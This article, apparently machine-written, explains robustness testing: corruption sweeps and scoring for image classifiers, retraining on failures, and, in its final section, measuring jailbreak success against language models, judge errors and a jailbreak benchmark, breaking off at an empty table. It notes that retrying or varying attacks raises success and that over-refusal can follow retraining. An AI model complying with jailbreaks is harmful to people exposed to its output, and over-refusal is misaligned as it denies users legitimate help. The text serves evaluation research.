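# Using robustness test results to find model weaknesses and guide retraining

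## What robustness tests measure and how they feed back into training

A robustness test measures how often a machine-learning model still gives the right answer after its input has changed in a way that should not affect the answer. For example, an image classifier should still recognize a stop sign in fog, and a chatbot should still refuse a request for bomb-making instructions that the user has rewritten as a poem. Testers call each such change a *transformation*. They apply many transformations to the same set of inputs and record the failures under each. A *corruption*, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy image compression, is a transformation that does not depend on the model under test. An *attack* is a transformation that someone chose or searched for because it makes that model fail.

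Developers also use the recorded failures to improve the model. If a classifier fails mostly in fog, they can train it on foggy images and test it again. The score will probably rise, but it is much harder to establish whether the new model performs better in bad weather generally or only in the kind of fog used in the test.

In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and so fails to warn the driver. The agency's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) was still asking Tesla for information.

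### How a model learns and how developers score it

Most image classifiers are trained by supervised learning, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* using the example of a stop-sign detector. Training starts with a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its correct label. For an image, $x_i$ is a list of pixel values, more than six million for one frame of high-definition video. The model $f$ is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss. The trained model is usually scored by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy on untransformed inputs is called *clean accuracy*.

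Accuracy on the training images means little, because a large model can come close to memorising them. Developers want a model to generalise, which means performing well on inputs that played no part in training, so they split their data into three sets. They use training data to set the parameters, and validation data to compare versions and choose settings such as how long to train. They use test data for neither purpose, only for the final estimate of performance. The EU's AI Act makes the same division in its definitions, listed in the European Commission's *Article 3*, which describes testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" before a system goes on the market. Paterson and colleagues divide the data further. Their developers may use an internal test set to judge candidate models, and may do another round of development if the results are bad. A separate set, the verification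 data, is collected independently of the model's development and is used only once the team considers the model fit for release.

Separating training data from test data doesn't help if near-copies of the same image end up in both. This mistake is easy to make in robustness work, because a foggy version of a photograph is a near-copy of the original. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested a drone detector on video with ten levels of synthetic fog and kept each clear video and all its foggy variants in the same split.

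### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the definition of corruption robustness that most later work uses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

The probability $P$ is the share of inputs $x$ from the ordinary data $D$ for which the model still predicts the correct label $y$ after a corruption $c$ is applied. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that share over the set of corruptions $C$, ideally weighting each by how often it occurs in the world. If a classifier scores 90% under noise and 60% under fog, its robustness is 75% with equal weights, but 88.5% if fog makes up only one in twenty of the degraded images it receives and noise makes up the rest. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built on this definition, weights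 its corruption types equally.

For robustness to attacks they give the common formulation

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $b$ is a small limit on its size. The average has gone, and a minimum over all permitted changes has replaced it. Read literally, the formula picks one harmful $\delta$ for the whole data set. Testers commonly use a stricter count that allows a different $\delta$ for each input, so that an input passes only if the model gets it right under every permitted change.

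Average-case and worst-case scores can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 road signs, each under ten different fogs, and misreads every sign in exactly one of its ten. Its average-case score is 90%, but its worst-case score is zero because a sign counts as correct only if the classifier reads it correctly in all ten fogs.

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) applied the strict count to classifiers for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The best model had 99.0% clean accuracy. Of the signs it classified correctly in clean images, it still classified at least 93.9% correctly at every tested setting of Gaussian noise, rotation or brightness, but virtually none when the test allowed small independent changes to every pixel. A smaller model with 97.4% clean accuracy kept about half of its correct classifications under the same pixel changes.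 The two networks took images of very different resolution, so the ranking between them deserves little weight, but the best model's high clean accuracy did not predict its failure on the pixel test.

Averaging over corruptions gives an estimate that more samples make more precise, while testing by attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case performance, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If the best available attack leaves 70% of inputs correct, the true worst-case figure is 70% or less, because a better attack may exist. Language-model testers usually report the complement of this figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output.

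Protection against attacks also doesn't reliably carry over to weather. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes attacks on images as fine-grained noise without meaning, and fog or blur as structured change across the whole picture. In the road-sign tests in *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a model trained against pixel attacks reached 54.0% accuracy in the heaviest rain, compared with 57.9% for one trained on clean images alone. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one failed defence against attacks made predictions much steadier under everyday disturbances. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls ordinary training accurate but brittle and worst-case training robust but overly conservative. It proposes a middle course that requires correct answers under most permitted changes rather than all.

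### Augmentation and fine-tuning

*Augmentation* means adding transformed copies of training inputs to the training data, with their labels unchanged. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) shifts, zooms and changes the contrast of its sign images so that the network learns from more varied examples. The method depends on the label still being correct after the change. A mirrored "no left turn" sign looks like "no right turn", and adding randomly flipped signs to the training images lowered accuracy by 6.78% in *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a road-sign data set with twelve graded conditions. Augmentation can also lower accuracy when the labels stay correct. When Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained with AugMix, a generic recipe that blends several simple image edits, accuracy in the heaviest rain was 29.7%, compared with 57.9%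 after training on clean images alone. They had left out part of the original AugMix training objective, which may account for some of the drop. Augmentation with rain from a learned generator gave between 59% and 70%, depending on the method and on how severe the training rain was.

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more specific data set. Berghoff and colleagues made their 99.0% classifier this way, starting with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and training it further on traffic signs. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from scratch. But it changes parameters the model already relies on, so performance can improve in fog and get worse on clear days. *Targeted retraining* is further training on data that a team chose because a test exposed a particular weakness. It often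 involves fine-tuning on augmented data.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a carmaker has a road-sign classifier with 98% accuracy on clean images (the figures for this classifier are invented). The team begins with a *sweep*, a test run that applies every transformation at every severity, or strength, to the same images. Average accuracy is 88%, below the required 90%. At this point the team decides only whether the model needs work, which requires a threshold set in advance. Paterson and colleagues, for example, required their stop-sign detector to reach a mean average precision (a detection score between 0 and 1) of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, obstruction and damage.

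The 88% figure doesn't show where the model is weak, so the team breaks it down by transformation, severity and type of sign. Most of the loss comes from fog at severity 3 and above, where accuracy is 61%, and speed-limit signs fare worst, so the team looks there first. Testing at closely spaced severity levels helps show where performance declines. In the drone study, detection fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, but most of that drop occurred in light to moderate fog. A test with only one fog setting would not have shown this. Combinations of transformations are also worth testing. Berghoff and colleagues measured 94.7% robustness to shifting a sign within the frame, 93.0% to rescaling it, and 85.5% to both together.

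The team next checks whether the low score is real. That table entry may be based on only forty speed-limit signs, with a few hard photographs lowering the score, so the team repeats the test on fresh images. It also examines how the fog was generated. Levy Birkental and colleagues warn that their generator does not model true distance and instead puts the strongest fog near the centre of the frame. Their drones also cluster there, because operators kept the camera pointed at them, so some of the measured loss may come from the generator. The team then knows which low scores to put on the repair list and which to drop.

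If fog stays on the list, the team looks for a cause. The training set may contain no foggy pictures, or low contrast may erase the difference between a 3 and an 8. At the highest severity, the fog may hide the sign completely, and retraining can't fix that. Sorting the failures by hand often helps, and Berghoff and colleagues found clusters such as signs in direct sunlight. Knowing the cause helps the team tell whether the fault lies in the data, the model, the camera or the test itself.

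The choice of remedy follows from that. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) sorts the published methods into augmentation, changes to how a model learns, and changes to the network's components. A team could also remove the fog from each picture before classifying it. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compared that with training on fog and found training more reliable; removing the fog helped mostly when the detector had never trained on it. If the carmaker picks fog augmentation, it should write down what result would count as success before anyone sees a new score.

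Retraining then produces several candidate versions, and developers use validation data to choose which one goes forward. It helps to change one thing at a time. Levy Birkental and colleagues gave their two detectors the same architecture, starting parameters and training schedule, and varied only the training images, so they could attribute the difference in performance to the fog in those images. Training on a mix of clear and foggy images improved detection at every fog level, by up to 0.320 in mean average precision, although detection still collapsed in the thickest fog.

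The team now reruns the entire sweep, including the clean images, to look for side effects. The drone detector's gains came with a 9.1% drop in clear-sky accuracy. Whether the gains justify that drop depends on how often the site has fog, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the tradeoff or go back a step. Language models retrained against attacks may develop a similar side effect called over-refusal, in which they turn down harmless requests.

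The last step is to test the model on something the team used in neither diagnosis nor training, such as photographs of real fog or a *held-out transformation*. The team uses the result to decide whether to release the model or run another round. They have to choose this test carefully, because a held-out condition can still resemble the training data. Temel and colleagues trained seven classifiers with added simulator images covering every condition except haze, and accuracy in haze rose for six of them. This may not show generalisation to an unknown condition, because they had made the haze partly with smoothing and exposure filters, and the training images already contained blur and overexposure made with the same kinds of filter.

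### Why the guiding scores cannot prove the repair

By the end of the loop, the fog score has risen from 61% to, say, 84%, but it now measures how well the classifier learned a condition it was trained on, rather than how it handles a new one. Wang and colleagues make explicit that the definition of corruption robustness requires training data containing none of the corruptions in the test. The higher score is useful if real fog resembles the training fog, but it is no evidence about sleet or a dirty lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that fitting a benchmark's own corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate robustness, and they supplied four extra corruptions for use during development. Their warning drew on earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalise to other types.

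The score would drift upwards even if the training data never included the test fog, because the team uses the score to choose between model versions. Suppose ten candidate versions all have a true accuracy of 80% in fog, and the team scores each on 400 foggy images. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 400} = 0.02$, or two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 83% on average, so a team that reports the winner's score will overstate its accuracy by about three points. Candidates tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

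The remedy is to keep two sets of tests, a *development suite* that the team may study as closely as it likes and a *sealed suite* that it leaves unopened until the final check. Paterson and colleagues use their verification data as a sealed suite and deliberately fill it with hard but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. A score on such data is a poor estimate of everyday accuracy, and it is a fair check on the repair only if the team has not used the data to decide what to fix. If the model fails and the team studies those failures before the next round, it needs new sealed data for the next final check.

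## Running a corruption sweep and reading its scores

The carmaker's sweep has the same format as the ImageNet-C benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The corruptions fall into four families: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severities, which makes 75 test conditions and 3.75 million images. Where they could, they also varied the corruption within a severity. For example, each image has its own fog pattern. They discouraged training on any of the 15 corruptions.

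A sweep gives one error rate for each condition, for a total of 76 numbers including the error on clean images. Later benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues list in their survey, mostly change the corruptions. For example, ImageNet-3DCC uses the scene's 3D geometry to make fog and blur more realistic.

### From 76 numbers to one score

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The simplest summary would be the plain average of all 75 error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided first, because some corruptions are harder than others for any model. Their reference was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The *corruption error* is

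$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. Both are usually given as percentages, so a model with a CE of 100 makes as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better.

A model can get a low mCE just by being accurate on everything, including clean images. To measure how much a model loses when the images get worse, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error from each term:

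$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

A model can do better than AlexNet on mCE but worse on relative CE. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE is 76.7. But its average relative CE is 105.0, which means corruption raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement on corrupted images from AlexNet to ResNet-50 came from better overall accuracy.

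### The worst corruption depends on the score

A team deciding what to repair will look at individual corruptions, where dividing by AlexNet's error matters a great deal. Hendrycks and Dietterich published AlexNet's average error for each corruption, so multiplying that figure by ResNet-50's CE gives ResNet-50's own error. For elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, that is $0.85 \times 64.6\% = 54.9\%$.

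| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 76.6 | 83 | 107 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 73.5 | 89 | 126 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 73.3 | 82 | 107 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 70.9 | 80 | 104 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 67.6 | 78 | 101 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 63.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 62.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 61.5 | 75 | 97 |
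| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61.3 | 78 | 107 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 60.6 | 71 | 89 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 55.3 | 77 | 111 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 54.9 | 85 | 146 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54.1 | 66 | 79 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 46.7 | 77 | 132 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32.2 | 57 | 62 |

The recovered errors average 61.0%, an accuracy of 39.0%. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured 39.2% directly in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, so the conversion is sound. The published CE values are whole numbers, though, so rows less than a point apart are effectively tied.

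Glass blur is ResNet-50's worst corruption by CE, followed by elastic distortion. Impulse noise is the worst by raw error, and elastic distortion drops to about twelfth. JPEG compression moves even further, from fourteenth by raw error to second by relative CE. Its ratio is high because ResNet-50 loses 23 points to it and AlexNet only 17, though both losses are modest.

Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any reference model would do, even one that is always wrong. With that reference, CE equals the raw error, and elastic distortion no longer looks urgent. Raw error weighted by how often each corruption occurs in use is a better starting point than CE for choosing repairs, because it counts the mistakes users will meet. A high CE is still a useful clue. Elastic distortion did relatively little damage to a much weaker network, so some of ResNet-50's 55% error may be avoidable.

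Dividing by the model's own clean error is riskier. Suppose model A has 5% error on clean images and 15% in fog, while model B has 20% and 40%. A makes fewer mistakes in fog, and its error rises by 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for B. But the ratio makes A look more fragile because A's error triples while B's doubles.

A real model can also have lower error than another on both clean and corrupted images but a higher ratio of corrupted to clean error. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, tested six models on corrupted handwritten digits. One network, trained against attacks that a second network generated, had 1.1% error on clean images and an average of 20.1% across the 15 corruptions, almost 19 times as much. Another, trained against a standard gradient-based attack, had higher error on both, at 1.6% and 21.2%, but its ratio was about 13.

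The first network also has a worse relative CE, 497 against 449, because one denominator is very small. The reference network in MNIST-C lost only 1.9 points to brightness, while the first network lost 67.9. That ratio of nearly 36 accounts for almost half of the 497. The brightness failure is real and severe, but a reader who sees only the average would think the weakness was spread across the suite.

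### Cliffs and slopes

Every score so far adds up the five severities, which hides how accuracy changes as the corruption gets more severe. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracy at each severity for Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. They tested it on corruptions applied in memory and on the JPEG files that Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute.

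| Accuracy (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, in memory | 68.2 | 63.4 | 53.9 | 30.7 | 9.7 |
| Fog, in memory | 67.3 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Contrast, JPEG files | 62.5 | 55.6 | 42.0 | 16.2 | 3.4 |
| Fog, JPEG files | 61.3 | 56.5 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 42.9 |

In fog, accuracy falls by at most about seven points from one severity level to the next. With the contrast corruption, the model does slightly better than in fog at severity 1, but it loses 23 points between severities 3 and 4. The contrast average of 45% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at any of the five levels.

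The two shapes call for different follow-up. With a slope, any reduction in severity, such as from a better camera, helps a little, and so does a better model. With a cliff, the team needs to find the threshold by testing closely spaced severity levels around it, then check whether images in deployment ever cross it. If they don't, the low average score is mostly irrelevant.

Scores at severity 5, the highest level, can be misleading because the object may no longer be visible. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test methods for adjusting a model's internal representations, leaves that level out for this reason. In the paper's heatmap for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, Gaussian noise does visible damage from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4, so the lower levels still reveal the weakness.

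### File formats and image pipelines

The lower half of the table above shows a second problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so each test image is compressed as well as corrupted. Inception v3 scored lower on those files than on the same corruptions applied in memory, by about nine points for defocus blur and contrast but less than two for zoom blur. Ford and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to compression artifacts.

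The difference also changed their assessment of one remedy, training the network on images with added Gaussian noise. This training raised accuracy under that noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. It also lowered average accuracy in fog by six points in memory, but barely changed it on the files. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats "in memory" and "on disk" as separate corruptions.

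Scores on clean images also depend on the software that decodes and resizes each image before it reaches the classifier, because libraries do this slightly differently. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran one ResNet-50 with six combinations of resizing method and library, and its clean accuracy ranged from 76.7% to 78.0%. Switching between three common decoders changed it by less than 0.03 points, but a fourth, NVIDIA's DALI, raised it by about 0.7. If a team changes its resizing library between the first sweep and the one after retraining, it could mistake a one-point shift for an effect of retraining.

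The model's normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using averages stored during training, can shift scores much more. Schneider and colleagues replaced those averages with ones computed on the corrupted images, without using labels or changing the learned weights, and ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2. They propose this method for cases where many images share one corruption, such as a car driving through a long sandstorm. But a tester who accidentally leaves these layers in training mode may record a big improvement that the deployed model won't have. Two sweeps are comparable only if the files, preprocessing and model settings all match.

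### Counting one weakness several times

ResNet-50's CE is nearly the same on ImageNet-C's three kinds of pixel noise (80, 82 and 83). If these scores reflect a single weakness, that weakness makes up a fifth of the mCE, and fixing it will lower the mCE in a way that looks like broad progress.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on noise tuned to be difficult for the model. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 51.1%. With the three noise corruptions excluded from the average, it rose from 42.3% to 47.7%. The method therefore helped with other corruptions too, but nearly two thirds of the overall gain came from the noise corruptions, which make up one fifth of the benchmark.

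Mu and Gilmer tried to avoid this when they built MNIST-C. They started with 31 candidate corruptions and trained networks on various combinations of them to see which ones caused similar failures. They kept only some from each group of near-duplicates, ending with 15. They also required each corruption to lower the accuracy of several models, leave the digit readable to a person, and be one that could plausibly occur outside the laboratory.

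Mu and Gilmer set the severities to expose failures, so their ordinary network's average accuracy of about 91% is not an estimate of its accuracy in use. Two corruptions account for more than half of the total loss in accuracy. Shifting the digit within the frame cut accuracy to 56.3%, and reducing the digit to its outlines cut accuracy to 67.2%. Under shot noise, the network still classified 98.3% of digits correctly.

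Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replaced judgement about similarity with a measurement. To compare corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of a network: $m_1$ with $c_1$ added to its training images, $m_2$ with $c_2$ added, and a standard copy with neither. Let $R^m_c$ be the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap is

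$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction is how much training on $c_1$ helps against $c_2$, divided by how much training on $c_2$ itself helps. The second swaps $c_1$ and $c_2$. If training on Gaussian noise helps against shot noise 90% as much as training on shot noise does, and the reverse figure is 80%, the overlap is 0.85.

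Laugros and colleagues computed this for every pair among 40 corruptions and sorted the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. They then tested the categories on 21 other models. Accuracy losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories.

They also tested whether a balanced suite better predicts performance on real images. They generated thousands of random suites and correlated the models' losses on each with their losses on five collections of natural images, such as sketches and photographs from unusual angles. Suites with two corruptions from each of the six categories had an average correlation of 0.740. As they made the number of corruptions per category more unequal, keeping the total at 12, the average fell to 0.680. Suites that covered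 more categories also had higher correlations, with six corruptions averaging 0.716 when drawn from all six categories and 0.668 when drawn from two.

These differences are modest and come from one set of 21 models. ImageNet-C reached 0.702, below the 0.748 of the largest balanced suites, but it outperformed them on ImageNet-V2, a collection made by repeating ImageNet's original selection process. Balancing a suite is probably worthwhile when it takes no extra work. A team with an existing suite can get part of the benefit by averaging within each category, then across categories.

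### A 2026 sweep of vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies the same format to models that answer questions about pictures. It tests 11 open-weight models on 49 transformations, 42 of them at three severities and the other seven, such as flips, at a single setting, for a total of 133 conditions. The questions are a sample of 869 items from MMBench, where answers depend heavily on the picture, and 532 items from MMMU-Pro, a harder set that relies more on reasoning and knowledge.

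The table gives the average drop in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the four model families.

| Transformation | Qwen3-VL: low / mid / high | InternVL3.5: low / mid / high |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
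| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Upsampling, which enlarges the image by interpolation, lowered all 11 models' MMBench scores the most, by 26 to 34 points. JPEG compression barely changed the scores. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models do worst when a transformation disturbs the image's spatial arrangement, perhaps because they process pictures as a grid of patches, but they did not test that explanation directly.

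Some of the drops may not come from model errors. Flipping images left to right lowered the score by 6.9 points and inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1, but the answer key stayed the same. If a question is about what is on the left, or what colour a car is, the transformation can change the correct answer.

The severity levels also need careful interpretation, because the testers chose what counts as "low" and "high". Low-severity glass blur did more damage than the strongest JPEG compression. The levels are also unevenly spaced, which can affect whether a curve looks like a cliff. The upsampling factor goes from 1.5 to 3 to 6, and Qwen3-VL lost 10.7 points over the first step and 15.6 over the second. Its curve therefore gets steeper when plotted by level but flatter when plotted by upsampling factor.

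Glass blur did less harm at higher severity in both families. Only the amount of smoothing changed between levels, so heavier smoothing may hide the scrambled pixels that confuse the models. More generally, 30% of the severity curves on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro did not get steadily worse. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to real model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds. Fixed seeds make a result repeatable on the same questions, but a reversal of one question in 532 was enough to count, so many of these cases are probably due to chance.

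As with ResNet-50, the choice of score affects the ranking. The reference model for mCE was Gemma-3-12B, which had the lowest clean accuracy on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mCE, 62.9, but that is almost the same as the ratio of its clean error to Gemma's (9.3% to 14.7%, or 63%). Most of the 133 conditions lower accuracy so little that mCE mainly repeats the comparison on clean images.

Saxena and colleagues also divide each drop by the accuracy a model gains from seeing the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B loses 5.2% of that gain on average, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B loses 3.9% and so stays closer to its own clean performance. The 8B model still answers more questions correctly under corruption and has the better mCE, 70.8 against 77.5.

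A model's behaviour can change under corruption even when its accuracy doesn't. At low severity on MMBench, 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) examine the probability the model assigns to each option as well as the answer it chooses. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 90% on a clean image and 40% on a blurred one may still choose it, so accuracy stays the same even though the answer is much less secure.

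One study tested 13 models across 19 corruptions and five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities the models gave their answers a worse guide to whether those answers were right. The 849 questions were chosen from a pool of 4,000, partly because corruption had changed three small models' answers to them. The study therefore shows that such hidden failures occur, but not how common they are on ordinary questions.

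## Breaking attack success down by harm category and attack type

A language model usually responds to an attack with free text, so someone has to decide whether the response counts as a failure, whereas answers in a corruption sweep can be checked against an answer key. Most of these attacks are *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

To measure an attack success rate (ASR), testers choose a harmful request, apply an attack that rewrites or wraps it, collect the model's response, and have a judge, usually another language model, mark the response harmful or harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how the ASR can change a great deal while the model stays the same.

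### Attempts and requests

Some testers count the share of single attempts that succeed. Others count the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $K = 392$ independent tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the 392 from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model. The attack that scored 89% had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while the one that scored 31% had only one. In their own test, they sent plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with its output set to be highly random, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on that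 model, under a different judge.

A stricter count, which requires a jailbreak to work on more than one attempt, lowered success rates by up to 30 percentage points in *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026). The choice of count should depend on the threat, since an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success. Attackers can also vary the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single version of an attack fails on some requests where other versions succeed, so a team that patches only that version may leave the model vulnerable to those requests.

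The choice of requests matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the adult-content category in a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. They also judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A high attack success rate in such a category may only show that the model answers reasonable questions.

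### The judge's errors

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks 14 points worse even though the two are equally safe.

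*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models. On subsets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also varied by model, attack and harm category. For unmodified requests, one judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

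These figures don't describe a whole test run, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy refusals. But an attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from flagged responses, and the human reviewers considered only 1,437 of these, about 22%, to be harmful. An attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless response. In one comparison, such an attack fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after correction for these false positives.

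Using several judges may not help, since they were sometimes wrong even when almost unanimous. It is safer to have people check a sample of flagged responses for each model and attack before retraining on the results. They also need to check a sample of unflagged responses to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

### Laying out the grid

For attack results, the equivalent of a corruption-by-severity table has a row for each harm category and a column for each attack type. Each cell shows the share of responses in that combination that the judge marked harmful. An extra column shows the baseline share for plain requests.

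Row and column averages can hide which combinations of harm category and attack type succeed. Suppose two harm categories and two attack types all have an average attack success rate of 30%. Every cell might be 30%, which suggests a general weakness, or two diagonal cells might be 60% and the other two 0%, which points to two specific combinations.

An overall average can also hide differences in how well a defence protects against each category of harm. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several conversational turns, reports first-attempt success rates of at least 79% for categories such as phishing and high-risk medical advice, and as low as 60% for others. The two defences tested lowered the overall rate but left some categories much less protected than others.

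### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a large test of this kind in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, three smaller and five larger, on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent every request in plain form and then in attacked forms, using twelve attacks from published research and other existing sources. Each test consisted of one text prompt and one reply.

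To choose the requests, they ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 models. They kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, then favoured the ones that most models handled safely. Two reviewers made the final selection. The baseline rates therefore apply only to this selected set and don't estimate how often these models give unsafe responses in ordinary use.

An automated evaluator scored most responses from 0 to 2 on two questions: whether the response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and whether it gave practical help. For nine hazards, a response counted as unsafe if it scored 2 on either question. For Privacy and Sexual Content, only the question about practical help applied.

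| Hazard | Plain requests: unsafe (%) | Under attack: unsafe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
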